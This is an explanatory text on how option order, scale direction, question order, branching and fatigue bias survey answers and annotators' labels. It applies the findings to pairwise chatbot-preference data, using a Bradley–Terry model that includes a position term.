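Any feedback format has to put something first, whether it is an option in a list, one end of a rating scale, or one of the responses an annotator compares. A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its position, regardless of its content. Survey researchers call it a primacy effect if it favours early options and a recency effect if it favours late ones. Most measurements of position effects come from opinion surveys, though one very large experiment studied feedback on a product.

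### Why people favour the top of a written list and the end of a spoken one

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, attribute both effects to which options people have time to think about. Someone reading a list starts at the top, with no earlier options on her mind. She tends to look for reasons to accept an option rather than reject it, so the options she considers most carefully gain the most. When she reaches the later ones, she is still thinking about the earlier ones and may also be comparing the later ones against them. If she is satisficing, she may take the first acceptable option.

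When an interviewer reads the options aloud instead of showing them, the second option interrupts the respondent's thoughts about the first, and the interviewer usually pauses longest after the last one. The respondent therefore has the most time to think of reasons to choose the last option, which is also the easiest to remember.

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction about written lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers handed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Two-thirds of the sample saw the standard card and one-third saw the same list in reverse order. The table shows how many people chose each quality, with its place on the card in brackets.

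| Quality | Standard card | Reversed card |
|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 26.4% (1st) | 10.1% (13th) |
| Is honest | 65.7% (3rd) | 48.4% (11th) |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 38.6% (5th) | 40.8% (9th) |
| Is considerate of others | 24.9% (11th) | 39.5% (3rd) |
| Is a good student | 6.5% (13th) | 16.4% (1st) |

Honesty was the most popular quality on both cards, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. Qualities near the middle barely changed. Order also made almost no difference when people then picked the three least important qualities, perhaps because the list was shorter by then and they had already read it.

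The effect was larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the satisficing explanation predicts. The cards were not assigned purely at random, and people who saw the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each question had two options, which is closer to a pairwise comparison than a list of 13. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when interviewers read it last instead of first. There was a statistically significant shift towards the last option in 19.2 percent of the experiments and towards the first in 1.8 percent. Order made no detectable difference in the rest.

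The shift again varied with education, averaging 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with at least some college education. It was also larger for harder questions and for options that were whole sentences rather than single words. Each earlier question in the interview added about 0.03 points to the shift, or 1.5 points after fifty questions, although Holbrook and colleagues found no such trend in experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

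The effect was weaker when people could start thinking before they heard the options. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so a listener may have an answer in mind before hearing the options. Answers to questions like this shifted about 1.5 points less than answers to questions that made people wait for the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". "Which response is more helpful?" also makes annotators wait, because they can't begin to judge until they have read a response.

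Eye-tracking is a more direct way to check how people read a written list. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements during a web survey and found that they looked longer at the first few options than at the last. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, report that in that small study about 10 percent of participants never looked at the last two options in a list of 12, and 75 to 80 percent skipped at least one option across the questions. People are unlikely to choose an option they haven't read. Longer looks are harder to interpret, since people may also keep looking at an option because they have already decided to choose it.

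### Which end of a rating scale comes first

A developer can't shuffle the points on a rating scale, but can choose which end to start from. This choice had a large effect on answers in Keusch and Yan (2018), *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, even though people can guess the other options once they have read the first. In the study, 502 members of an Austrian online panel rated brand logos and advertisements on lists of adjectives. The six-point scale ran from "does not apply at all" to "totally applies" for a random half, and in the opposite direction for the rest. The table shows, for some of the adjectives, the share of people who chose one of the three lowest ratings.

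| Adjective | Scale starts at the low end | Scale starts at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (first brand) | 68.0% | 32.5% |
| Romantic (second brand) | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Likeable (third brand) | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Serious (third brand) | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Masculine (fifth brand) | 95.6% | 80.6% |

All 55 ratings in the experiment shifted towards the start of the scale, by 14 to 36 percentage points. People who misread the scale and answered backwards could not have produced this pattern, because their mistakes would have raised the ratings of adjectives that most people rejected and lowered those of adjectives that most people accepted.

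Keusch and Yan found a larger effect among people who rushed through the questionnaire, but others showed it too. Age and education made no significant difference. Keusch and Yan therefore doubt that satisficing is the whole explanation. Another possibility is that people start from the first point on the scale, move along it until a rating seems acceptable, and stop too soon.

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten earlier studies. In all but one, the average difference was between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations, and in the other it was 0.66. In Höhne and Lenzner (2015), *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, 84 people answered questions about competition and visibility. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations with horizontal scales and 0.24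 with vertical ones, and neither was statistically significant.

Höhne and Lenzner recommend avoiding vertical scales where possible, partly because most people did not look at the bottom option. But the vertical scales in their experiment always came second and were used with different questions, so the layout may not have caused the difference. The horizontal scales in the Austrian study produced far larger shifts. This may be partly because that study used long grids of adjectives, or because people lacked firm views on whether a logo is trustworthy.

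If a developer keeps only responses rated in the upper half of a scale, a shift like the one for "trustworthy" would change the share kept from 32.0 to 67.5 percent. A shift that affects every response equally does less harm when the developer only wants to know which response scored higher. A developer could measure the effect by reversing the scale for a random half of annotators, but reversing it from item to item for the same annotator would probably cause mistakes.

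On a comparison scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the options favouring A come first. If annotators lean towards the start of the scale and also favour the response they read first, both tendencies help A. Randomly choosing which response appears as A balances their combined effect across responses, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Option order in a call-quality survey

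In *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Gupchup, Beyrami and colleagues (2018) tested option order in a survey that followed internet calls. Users could tick problems they had noticed, such as echo or frozen video. About 450,000 calls used the original fixed order and another 450,000 used a random one. On video calls, the experiment also varied whether the list of audio problems or the list of video problems appeared on the left. In the fixed version, the audio list was always on the left.

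Randomizing the order of the options reduced reports of "I could not hear any sound", which had been first on the audio list, by 26.7 percent. Reports of "I could not see any video", which had been first on the video list, fell by 20.4 percent. These are relative changes, because Microsoft kept the actual rates confidential. If 10 percent of users had reported the audio problem with the fixed order, about 7.3 percent would have reported it with the random order.

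Reports of four video problems lower on the list rose by 10 to 28 percent. Reports of the lower audio problems hardly rose, although these problems also now sometimes appeared at the top. Gupchup and colleagues conclude that the side of the screen also mattered, because the audio list lost the advantage of always being on the left. The experiment changed the order and the side at the same time, so it doesn't measure their effects separately.

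The fixed order could have misdirected the company's engineers. On mobile phones, calls in which one person couldn't hear the other had appeared to contribute twice as much to poor ratings as any other problem. Once the order was random, distorted sound and poor images were about as common as that problem. On average, mobile users also ticked options 49 percent less often if they had to scroll to reach them. That figure does not come from the randomised comparison, which covered desktop calls, so the options further down may also have described rarer problems.

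Randomising the order of the response options only slightly reduced the share of users who ticked any of them. The relative drop was 1.6 percent on video calls and 1.4 percent on audio calls, though the drop on audio calls could have been due to chance.

### Two chatbot answers on one screen

None of these experiments measured how position affects an annotator's choice between two chatbot answers, and even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Because the answers are written, the one on the left may have an advantage if annotators read it first. But there are only two answers, and primacy effects are more common in long lists. Long answers may also strain memory, so an annotator who has just finished the second may remember its good points better than those of the first.

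The effect of order could also depend on the quality of the answers. Höhne and Lenzner describe a theory from Norbert Schwarz, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann that closer attention to an option helps it only if the option prompts thoughts in its favour. If the first option prompts objections, closer attention counts against it, and people favour the later one. An annotator comparing two poor answers might therefore find more faults in the first and choose the second. If the question asks which answer is more harmful, finding more faults in the first could lead her to choose it.

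In Selivanova and Krabbe's (2018) *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, ten people chose between descriptions of health conditions shown side by side and looked slightly longer at the one on the left. The sample was tiny, and looking longer at a description is not the same as preferring it.

Placing one answer above the other makes the reading order more predictable, but a long first answer can push the second off the screen. The annotator then has to scroll back and forth to compare them, and if she is satisficing, she may read only the top one properly. Side-by-side columns avoid this on a wide monitor, but on a phone they usually become a vertical list.

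Chatbots often display an answer a few words at a time, so speed can also affect which answer an annotator reads first. If the answer on the right appears first, she will probably start there. She may also simply like the faster answer more. Randomly swapping sides doesn't balance this advantage, since a faster model is faster on either side. If the developer wants judgments of the text alone, the interface should hold both answers until they are complete and then show them together. If speed is part of what users value, the developer can measure its effect separately by adding random delays.

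### A Bradley–Terry model with a position term

Adding one number to the Bradley–Terry formula shows what a position effect does to the data. As before, d is the difference between the scores of responses A and B. The new term, b, is the advantage of being first. A negative b means that the second position has the advantage. The probability that an annotator chooses A becomes:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when A is first

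P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when A is second

When two responses are equally good and b = 0.2, annotators choose the first one 55 percent of the time. Moving a response from second place to first therefore raises its share from 45 to 55 percent. The average shift in the telephone experiments was much smaller, at 2.19 points. For an evenly split question, that corresponds to an advantage of about 0.04 for the last option.

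Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one that is equally good, and the interface shows the new model first in 80 percent of trials. The new model's share of wins is:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%

More data won't correct this. With 10,000 comparisons the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the three-point lead would look convincing. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would learn a gap of about 0.12 in favour of whatever distinguishes the new model's answers, such as their length or tone.

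Showing each model first equally often brings the share back to 50 percent. Counterbalancing does this exactly, and random assignment does it on average. Chance imbalances rarely matter much in a large project. Even if the new model happened to come first in 60 percent of trials, it would win only 51 percent of them.

Balancing positions does not restore the original probabilities when one response is better. The table gives an example in which A has a true advantage of d = 1.

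| Position term b | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average with balanced positions | Difference inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 72.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |

A response that already wins most of the time gains less from being shown first than it loses from being shown second. With b = 0.5, being first raises A's share by 8.7 percentage points and being second lowers it by 10.9, so the average falls from 73.1 to 72.0 percent. A reward model trained on these choices would slightly underestimate the difference between the responses. The underestimate is trivial when the position effect is small but reaches a fifth of the true difference when b = 1.

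### What random order does and does not fix

Randomising the order so that each answer is equally likely to appear first or second prevents position from systematically helping one model or style of answer. This holds even if annotators favour the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones.

Shuffling the order does not correct the individual comparison. Krosnick and Alwin pointed out that shuffling the options for each survey respondent turns a systematic error into random error but leaves each person's answer distorted. In the formula, whenever the true difference d is smaller than b, the worse response wins most of the comparisons in which it comes first. With d = 0.3 and b = 0.5, it wins 55 percent of them. Many projects collect only one judgment per pair, so some of these wrong judgments enter the training data uncorrected. The reward model can average them out over many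 similar pairs, but the developer needs more labels to reach the same precision.

Random order can also hide careless work. Suppose one annotator in five always clicks the response on the left. Their choices would give one model a suspicious advantage if positions were fixed, but random positions split them evenly between the models, so they look like ordinary disagreement. For a pair with a true difference of 1, A's share of the choices falls from 73.1 to 68.5 percent and the inferred difference falls to 0.78. It is better to find these annotators and remove their labels, which the developer can do only if it has recorded the positions.

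### Estimating the position effect

If many annotators judge the same pair in both orders, two percentages are enough to estimate b. Write p₁ for the share who choose A when it is first and p₂ for the share when it is second:

b = ½ [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

d = ½ [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

With shares of 81.8 and 62.2 percent, the two logarithms are 1.5 and 0.5, so b = 0.5 and d = 1. Keeping the two orders separate recovers the true difference of 1, whereas averaging them gave 0.94.

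Since few projects have that many judgments of one pair, a developer would normally estimate a single b from the whole dataset. During training, the program adds b to the score of whichever response came first and adjusts b along with the reward model. Afterwards the developer discards b and keeps the scores. This method also corrects the earlier unbalanced test, in which the new model came first in 80 percent of trials. It can't correct a test in which the new model always came first, because the data then determine only the sum d + b, and any value of b fits equally well.

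A quicker check is to count how often annotators choose the first response when positions are random. A share of 55 percent suggests a b of about 0.2, or somewhat more if many pairs have a clear winner. Small pilots won't settle the matter, because the margin of error with 200 comparisons is about seven percentage points. A developer would need roughly 8,000 comparisons to reduce the margin to the size of the average effect in the telephone experiments, and more if a few annotators supplied most of them.

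A single estimate of b for the whole project can also hide position effects. If annotators favour the first of two good responses and the second of two bad ones, the effects may cancel and leave b close to zero. Separate estimates for good pairs and bad pairs would reveal both effects. Comparing pairs of similar quality with pairs in which one response is clearly better helps to identify the cause. Under the formula, position matters less as the gap in quality grows. With b = 0.5 and d = 3, moving A from second place to first raises its share by only about five points. If a fifth of annotators always click on the left, the same move raises A's share by 20 points, however obvious the better response is.

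All of this requires knowing each response's position, but a record containing only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response doesn't show which was on the left. The developer has to store that position too, and preferably the time at which each response appeared.

Telling annotators to ignore position is a weaker safeguard than randomizing the order. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions, as Eckman and colleagues note. Annotators who do read them may not know that position affects their choices, because the effect can come from reading order and memory rather than a wish to favour one side. Some may overcorrect and favour the other side. Krosnick and Alwin suggested instead warning people that a question is difficult and needs extra concentration, but they had not tested this. Random order works whether or not annotators cooperate, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend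 rotating response options routinely in surveys. A developer who also wants to try an instruction can give it to a random half of the annotators and compare the estimates of b from the two halves.

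## The order and grouping of questions and items

An annotator's answer can change because of the questions or items before it or beside it, which is called a context effect. One example is the extra support for the Monetary Control Bill after a block of questions about inflation. The classic experiments on question order were done in opinion surveys, and researchers have since tested order and grouping in text classification. The evidence about how they affect choices between chatbot answers is indirect.

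### How one question changes the answer to the next

An earlier question can move a later answer towards the earlier answer or whatever the earlier question brought to mind (assimilation), or away from it (contrast).

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the best-known case of assimilation in 1950. In 1948, interviewers had asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. The table shows the share who said yes.

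| Question | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters in the US, 1948 | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters in Russia, 1948 | 90% | 66% |
| Communist reporters in the US, 1980 | 55% | 75% |
| American reporters in Russia, 1980 | 82% | 64% |

Most people who were asked first about American reporters said Russia should let those reporters in. Many then apparently felt that they couldn't fairly keep Communist reporters out. People who started by refusing Communist reporters were less willing to demand access for Americans. Survey researchers attribute this to a norm of evenhandedness. The shift on Communist reporters was 37 percentage points in 1948 and 20 in 1980, so the size of even a well-established order effect can vary.

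Schuman and Presser's 1981 book reports an apparent contrast effect. They asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Sixty-one percent said yes when this question came first, but only 48 percent did when it followed a question about abortion where there was a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support in the case of a defect was about 84 percent in either order. Not wanting more children may look like a weak reason next to a serious defect, or people may exclude the case they have just considered and take the broader question to be about all other cases.

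In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018), Stark, Silber and colleagues tested an evenhandedness effect and the abortion effect in the United States and 11 other countries. The abortion effect appeared even in some countries where neither contrast nor subtraction predicted it, so Stark and colleagues doubt that either was the cause there. Unlike many effects of response-option order, neither effect depended on education, so satisficing probably doesn't explain them.

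Subtraction has clearer support in a study of life satisfaction. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with their marriages. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first, presumably because people still had their marriages in mind when they judged their lives. When questions about work and leisure also came before the question about life, the correlation was 0.46.

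In another version, a single introduction announced both the question about marriage and the question about life. The marriage question again came first, but the correlation was only 0.18. People seem to have thought that they had already reported on their marriages and should now describe the rest of their lives. The same earlier question can therefore produce assimilation or something close to contrast, depending on whether people think the later question still covers the earlier topic.

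### How often question order matters

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the marriage result in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published psychology findings with much larger samples. They measured the order effect as q, the difference between the two correlations after a standard transformation. The original correlations of 0.67 and 0.32 give a q of 0.48. In the replication q was −0.07, so the correlation was slightly weaker when the marriage question came first. Earlier research on well-being had already raised doubts. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz found a large order effect in 1988 with questions about dating and general happiness, but when Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled experiments of this kind in 2005, the typical effect was small.

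A survey of Facebook users gives an idea of how large order effects are when the questions were not chosen to produce them. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, analysed answers from 11,793 people to 53 questions about the company and its product, shown in random order. Moving a question from the start of the survey to the end changed its average answer by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. They also estimated how each question affected the one right after it. About 10 percent of the possible pairs showed some effect, usually below 0.2 standard deviations, but the pattern differed between pairs starting at odd-numbered positions and those starting at even-numbered positions, so most of these effects could be noise.

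The estimates of position effects used only completed surveys, about 30 percent of the total, so they leave out people who got bored or annoyed and quit. A follow-up with about 4,200 people in each of three groups compared a random order with one chosen by an algorithm and one chosen by a survey expert. Average answers again shifted by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. But question order can also change the data by changing who finishes the survey. More people dropped out under the algorithm's order, possibly because it put controversial questions near the start.

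These results suggest that order rarely matters much between two arbitrary questions. But in annotation tasks, people answer closely related questions about the same text, one after another, which is much more like the reporters experiment than the Facebook survey.

### Five ways to ask two questions about a tweet

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested this in the experiment with one or two screens mentioned earlier. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Three people labelled each of the 3,000 English-language tweets in each version, giving about 44,900 judgments.

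| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

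The order of the two questions about a single tweet made little difference. Offensive language barely changed, and hate speech was 1.4 points lower when its question came second. Kern and colleagues report this drop as clearly significant (t = 5.93), but the effect is probably less certain than that. Treating all of the roughly 9,000 labels in each version as independent gives a t value of only about 2.1. Accounting for the up to 50 labels from each person would normally lower this value, though using the same tweets in both versions should raise it somewhat.

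Order mattered more when people finished one question for every tweet before starting the other. They labeled tweets as offensive 59.0 percent of the time when that task came first and 54.4 percent when it came second. For hate speech, the rate fell from 33.5 to 31.8 percent. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the cause, but people doing the second task were also seeing every tweet for the second time, and an insult may be less shocking on a second reading. In their slides about the experiment, *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues also mention motivated misreporting as a possible cause, in which people give false answers to save themselves work. That seems less likely here, because everyone had to answer both questions whatever they said.

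Separating the two tasks also raised the share of hate speech labels, which was 26.8 percent on the single screen. With hate speech first, it was 29.6 percent when the questions alternated and 33.5 percent when they came in blocks. With offensive language first, it was 28.2 and 31.8 percent. This suggests that people found less hate speech the closer together the two questions were. Someone who has to consider both categories for the same tweet may decide that it is merely offensive. This explains only part of the results, because offensive language labels don't follow the same pattern.

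The instructions probably allowed such effects. They defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but included an example tweet that supposedly contained both hate speech and offensive language. Annotators might therefore choose one label or two, depending on whether they noticed the definition or remembered the example. A clearer definition might have made the layout matter less.

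### Ticking all that apply

Kern and colleagues say the single-screen version is probably the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. But it produced a smaller share of offensive-language labels (by 7.2 percentage points) and hate-speech labels (by 2.8 points) than the two-screen version that asked about hate speech first.

Survey researchers have found the same tendency. In 2006 Jolene Smyth and colleagues reported 16 comparisons between lists that asked people to tick everything that applied and lists that asked for a yes or no to each entry. In all 16, people endorsed more entries in the yes/no format, and they also took longer. The researchers concluded that people think harder about each entry when they have to answer it, whereas with a tick-all list they may stop once they have ticked enough. An empty box on a tick-all list can also mean either "no" or "didn't consider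 it".

For the tweets, stopping early explains only some of the missing labels. Hate speech was the first option on the screen, so an annotator who ticked it and moved on would leave out the label for offensive language, but not the one for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that seeing both options together may also lead people to exaggerate the distinction between them and look for the one label that fits best. They say they should have added a version with the options reversed, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the order on the screen.

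The yes/no format isn't necessarily more accurate, because asking "Does this tweet contain offensive language?" may prompt annotators to look for something to object to. The extra labels would then include false alarms as well as offensive language that annotators would otherwise have missed, and nobody had a correct set of labels to check against.

### What carried over into the models

To compare the versions tweet by tweet, Kern and colleagues took the majority label from the three people who had judged each tweet in each version. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Between pairs of versions, alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures look low partly because different people labelled each version, and two groups of three would disagree even when using the same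 version. Without a measure of that disagreement, alpha doesn't show how much the layout contributed. Researchers later reanalysed the same data to try to separate the effect of the layout from differences between labellers.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They trained ten models for each version and each kind of label. The table gives the average balanced accuracy when the test labels came from all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 0.5.

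| Version that supplied the training labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Blocks, hate speech first | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Blocks, offensive language first | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The differences were modest, and no version was best for both labels. The tick-all version gave the worst models for offensive language. Asking about hate speech second for each tweet gave the worst models for hate speech, but asking about offensive language second did not have the same effect on the models for offensive language.

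Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions, which suggests that they did not learn a different idea of hate speech from each layout. For nearly every model, performance depended on which version the test labels came from. All the models for offensive language did worse on labels from the tick-all version. They also did worse on labels from the version in which offensive language was the second block than on those from the version in which it was the first, which fits the idea that people got tired. The layouts therefore seem to differ partly in how predictable their labels are. A developer who collects both training and test labels with one layout could get a higher score because the test labels are easier to predict, and wrongly conclude that the model is better.

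But some of the difference did reach the models. For offensive language, the tick-all model's predictions agreed with those of the other four models at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, much better than the majority labels had. Training apparently averaged out many quirks of individual annotators, but not the effect of ticking boxes on the offensive-language labels.

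Kern and colleagues suggest varying the layout within a project, so that no single layout determines the labels or the test.

### When the first answer decides what comes next

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment that also used tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, found a larger effect of order. Hate speech made up 46.6 percent of the labels when annotators were asked about it first and 39.3 percent when they were asked about it second. The share for offensive language was slightly lower when it came first (33.8 percent) than when it came second (35.4 percent), so the results do not fit a simple advantage for whichever question comes first.

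The reason may be how the questions branched. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets each. Annotators who were asked about hate speech first saw the question about offensive language only if they answered no, while those who were asked about offensive language first saw the question about hate speech only if they answered yes. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two, assuming that each tweet received one label and that few people answered "don't know".

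| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | about 19% |
| Hate speech first, "yes" ends the item | 46.6% | 35.4% | about 18% |
| Offensive language first, "no" ends the item | 39.3% | 33.8% | about 27% |

In both branching versions, annotators more often chose the answer that ended the item. They may have learned which answer spared them a question, as survey respondents do when a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. The branches also restrict what annotators can report. A politely worded tweet that calls for a group's expulsion might be hateful without seeming offensive, and an annotator who said it wasn't offensive would never see the question about hate speech.

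Annotators also avoid extra work in other tasks. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that people corrected fewer errors in AI-generated labels when they had to type in the right value after flagging a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) explains that, in general, if one label requires extra work, such as a justification, annotators are likely to notice and favour the others.

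In Kern's experiment, annotators answered both questions regardless of their first answer, and order shifted the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 here. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that branching had a larger effect than order. Preference tasks often branch, for example by requiring an explanation whenever an annotator calls a response unsafe. A project that does this will probably record fewer unsafe responses than its annotators noticed. Asking for an explanation of every answer, or of a random sample, removes the incentive to avoid the "unsafe" label.

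### The item before this one

Contrast can also occur between items. In the slides by Eckman and colleagues, annotators who first saw less hateful tweets then labelled 51 percent of a set of middling tweets as hate speech, compared with 33 percent for those who first saw more hateful tweets, apparently because the middling tweets seemed mild by comparison.

Collecting more labels per tweet doesn't help if everyone sees the items in the same order, because majority voting cancels errors that differ between people but magnifies an error they share. Suppose three people judge a middling tweet independently and the majority decides its label. If each has a 51 percent chance of calling it hate speech, the majority does so just over half the time. If each has a 33 percent chance, the majority does so only about 25 percent of the time.

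Annotators sometimes notice the effect of order. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were, and one reported that several highly subjective texts in a row made her score the next ones lower than she otherwise would have. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so order may explain some of their disagreement, although one person's impression is weak evidence.

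Comparisons should be less vulnerable than ratings to this kind of contrast. If a terrible pair of answers makes both responses in the next pair seem better by the same amount s, the difference between them stays the same:

(r_A + s) − (r_B + s) = r_A − r_B

If an earlier item makes two responses both seem better, an annotator who rates them one at a time would give both a higher score, but her choice between them wouldn't change. Her choice can change if the earlier item affects what she looks for, as a prompt about fraud might lead her to favour the more cautious response. The earlier item can also affect whether she chooses options such as "both are bad", which depend on how good the responses seem in absolute terms.

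### Fatigue, learning and drift

Answers can also change with how long someone has been working, regardless of the previous item. In a 2024 study, Beck and colleagues found that annotators became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. Beck describes the effect as statistically significant but small. It could have several causes. Tired annotators may choose "no" because it takes less thought. Annotators who have seen dozens of insults may have grown used to them, which would be a gradual contrast effect. Or they may have learned to apply the developer's definition more accurately, in which case the later labels are better.

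These explanations predict different mistakes on items with known answers. Fatigue should make annotators less accurate overall, while learning should make them more accurate. If they have only become harder to shock, they should miss more hateful tweets but also wrongly label fewer tweets as hateful.

Response times are a limited guide to whether annotators are learning or bored, because both can make people faster. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets, and treated this as a separate early phase. Someone who works faster at tweet 30 than at tweet 5 may therefore have learned the task, while someone who speeds up again at tweet 300 is more likely to be bored. Experiments with 20 or 50 items per person, such as those on hate speech, mostly cover the learning period, whereas commercial annotators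 may label hundreds of items.

A more direct check is to repeat items without telling the annotators. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, had two annotators mark sentences as annoying or not, with 80 items secretly repeated for each. One gave the same label both times for 61 of them and the other for 67, with no clear movement towards or away from "annoying". But for papers from 2026, the share of sentences the second annotator marked as annoying rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change came between sessions. Fitting a gradual trend to the whole job would have made this look like growing irritation.

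The usual remedy is to show each annotator the items in a different random order, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes that keeping similar items apart also helps. Random order spreads the effects of fatigue and contrast evenly across the items, so comparisons between groups of items remain fair, but it doesn't correct the overall rate at which annotators apply a label. If annotators mark less hate speech as they get tired, the dataset will have too few hate speech labels, whatever order the tweets appeared in.

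Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which the model selects the items whose labels would improve it most. The model may select many borderline cases in a row or concentrate on one kind of text. Beck argues that developers have to weigh the bias from a non-random order against the number of labels they avoid collecting. One compromise is to have the model select a batch of items and then shuffle the batch for each annotator.

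### Scoring separate qualities before an overall choice

Preference projects often ask annotators to score qualities such as accuracy and tone as well as make an overall choice. These are questions about parts and a whole, like survey questions about satisfaction with marriage and with life. Scoring accuracy first may lead an annotator to give it more weight in her overall choice. Or she may think she has already dealt with accuracy and base her choice on everything else.

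A small change in weight can reverse a close choice. Suppose response A to the landlord question is 2 points better on completeness and response B is 1.5 points better on warmth. If the annotator gives both qualities equal weight, A leads by 0.25, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 56 percent chance of winning. If a question about completeness raises the weight of completeness to 0.6, A's chance rises to 65 percent. If a question about warmth instead raises the weight of warmth to 0.6, A's chance falls to 48 percent. A reward model trained on the last version would learn to score B higher, although the annotator's opinion of each quality never changed.

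In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked two questions about each pair of answers on the same page. Each pair contained a real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit and an AI-written answer to the same question. A hundred students judged all 400 pairs. They first chose which answer looked more like the work of a real user of the site, and then which one they would prefer to like or endorse. The researchers told them to treat these as separate judgments. The table shows how often the majority picked the AI answer, and how often the majority picked different answers for the two questions.

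| How the AI answer was produced | Looked more human | Preferred | Different picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Imitating a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Revised to remove over-explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The students clearly didn't just repeat their first answer. When their two picks differed, they nearly always preferred the AI answer even though the other one looked more human. Judging from the percentages, the reverse happened in only about 2 of the 134 pairs for the direct requests.

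Yet the first question could have influenced the second. A student who had just identified the human answer might favour it out of sympathy, or might feel, as people did about the reporters, that it was fair to give the other answer something too. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such priming. All 80,000 judgments came from pages with both questions, so there is no comparison group. Showing a random half of the students only the preference question would have measured the effect. It could matter for the direct requests, where the AI answers' share of preferences had a 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 68 percent.

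Order doesn't always matter in such tasks. It didn't affect verdicts in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, perhaps because their rules specified exactly which features counted and left annotators little freedom to change how much weight they gave each one. Annotators have much more freedom when they make an overall choice between two chatbot answers.

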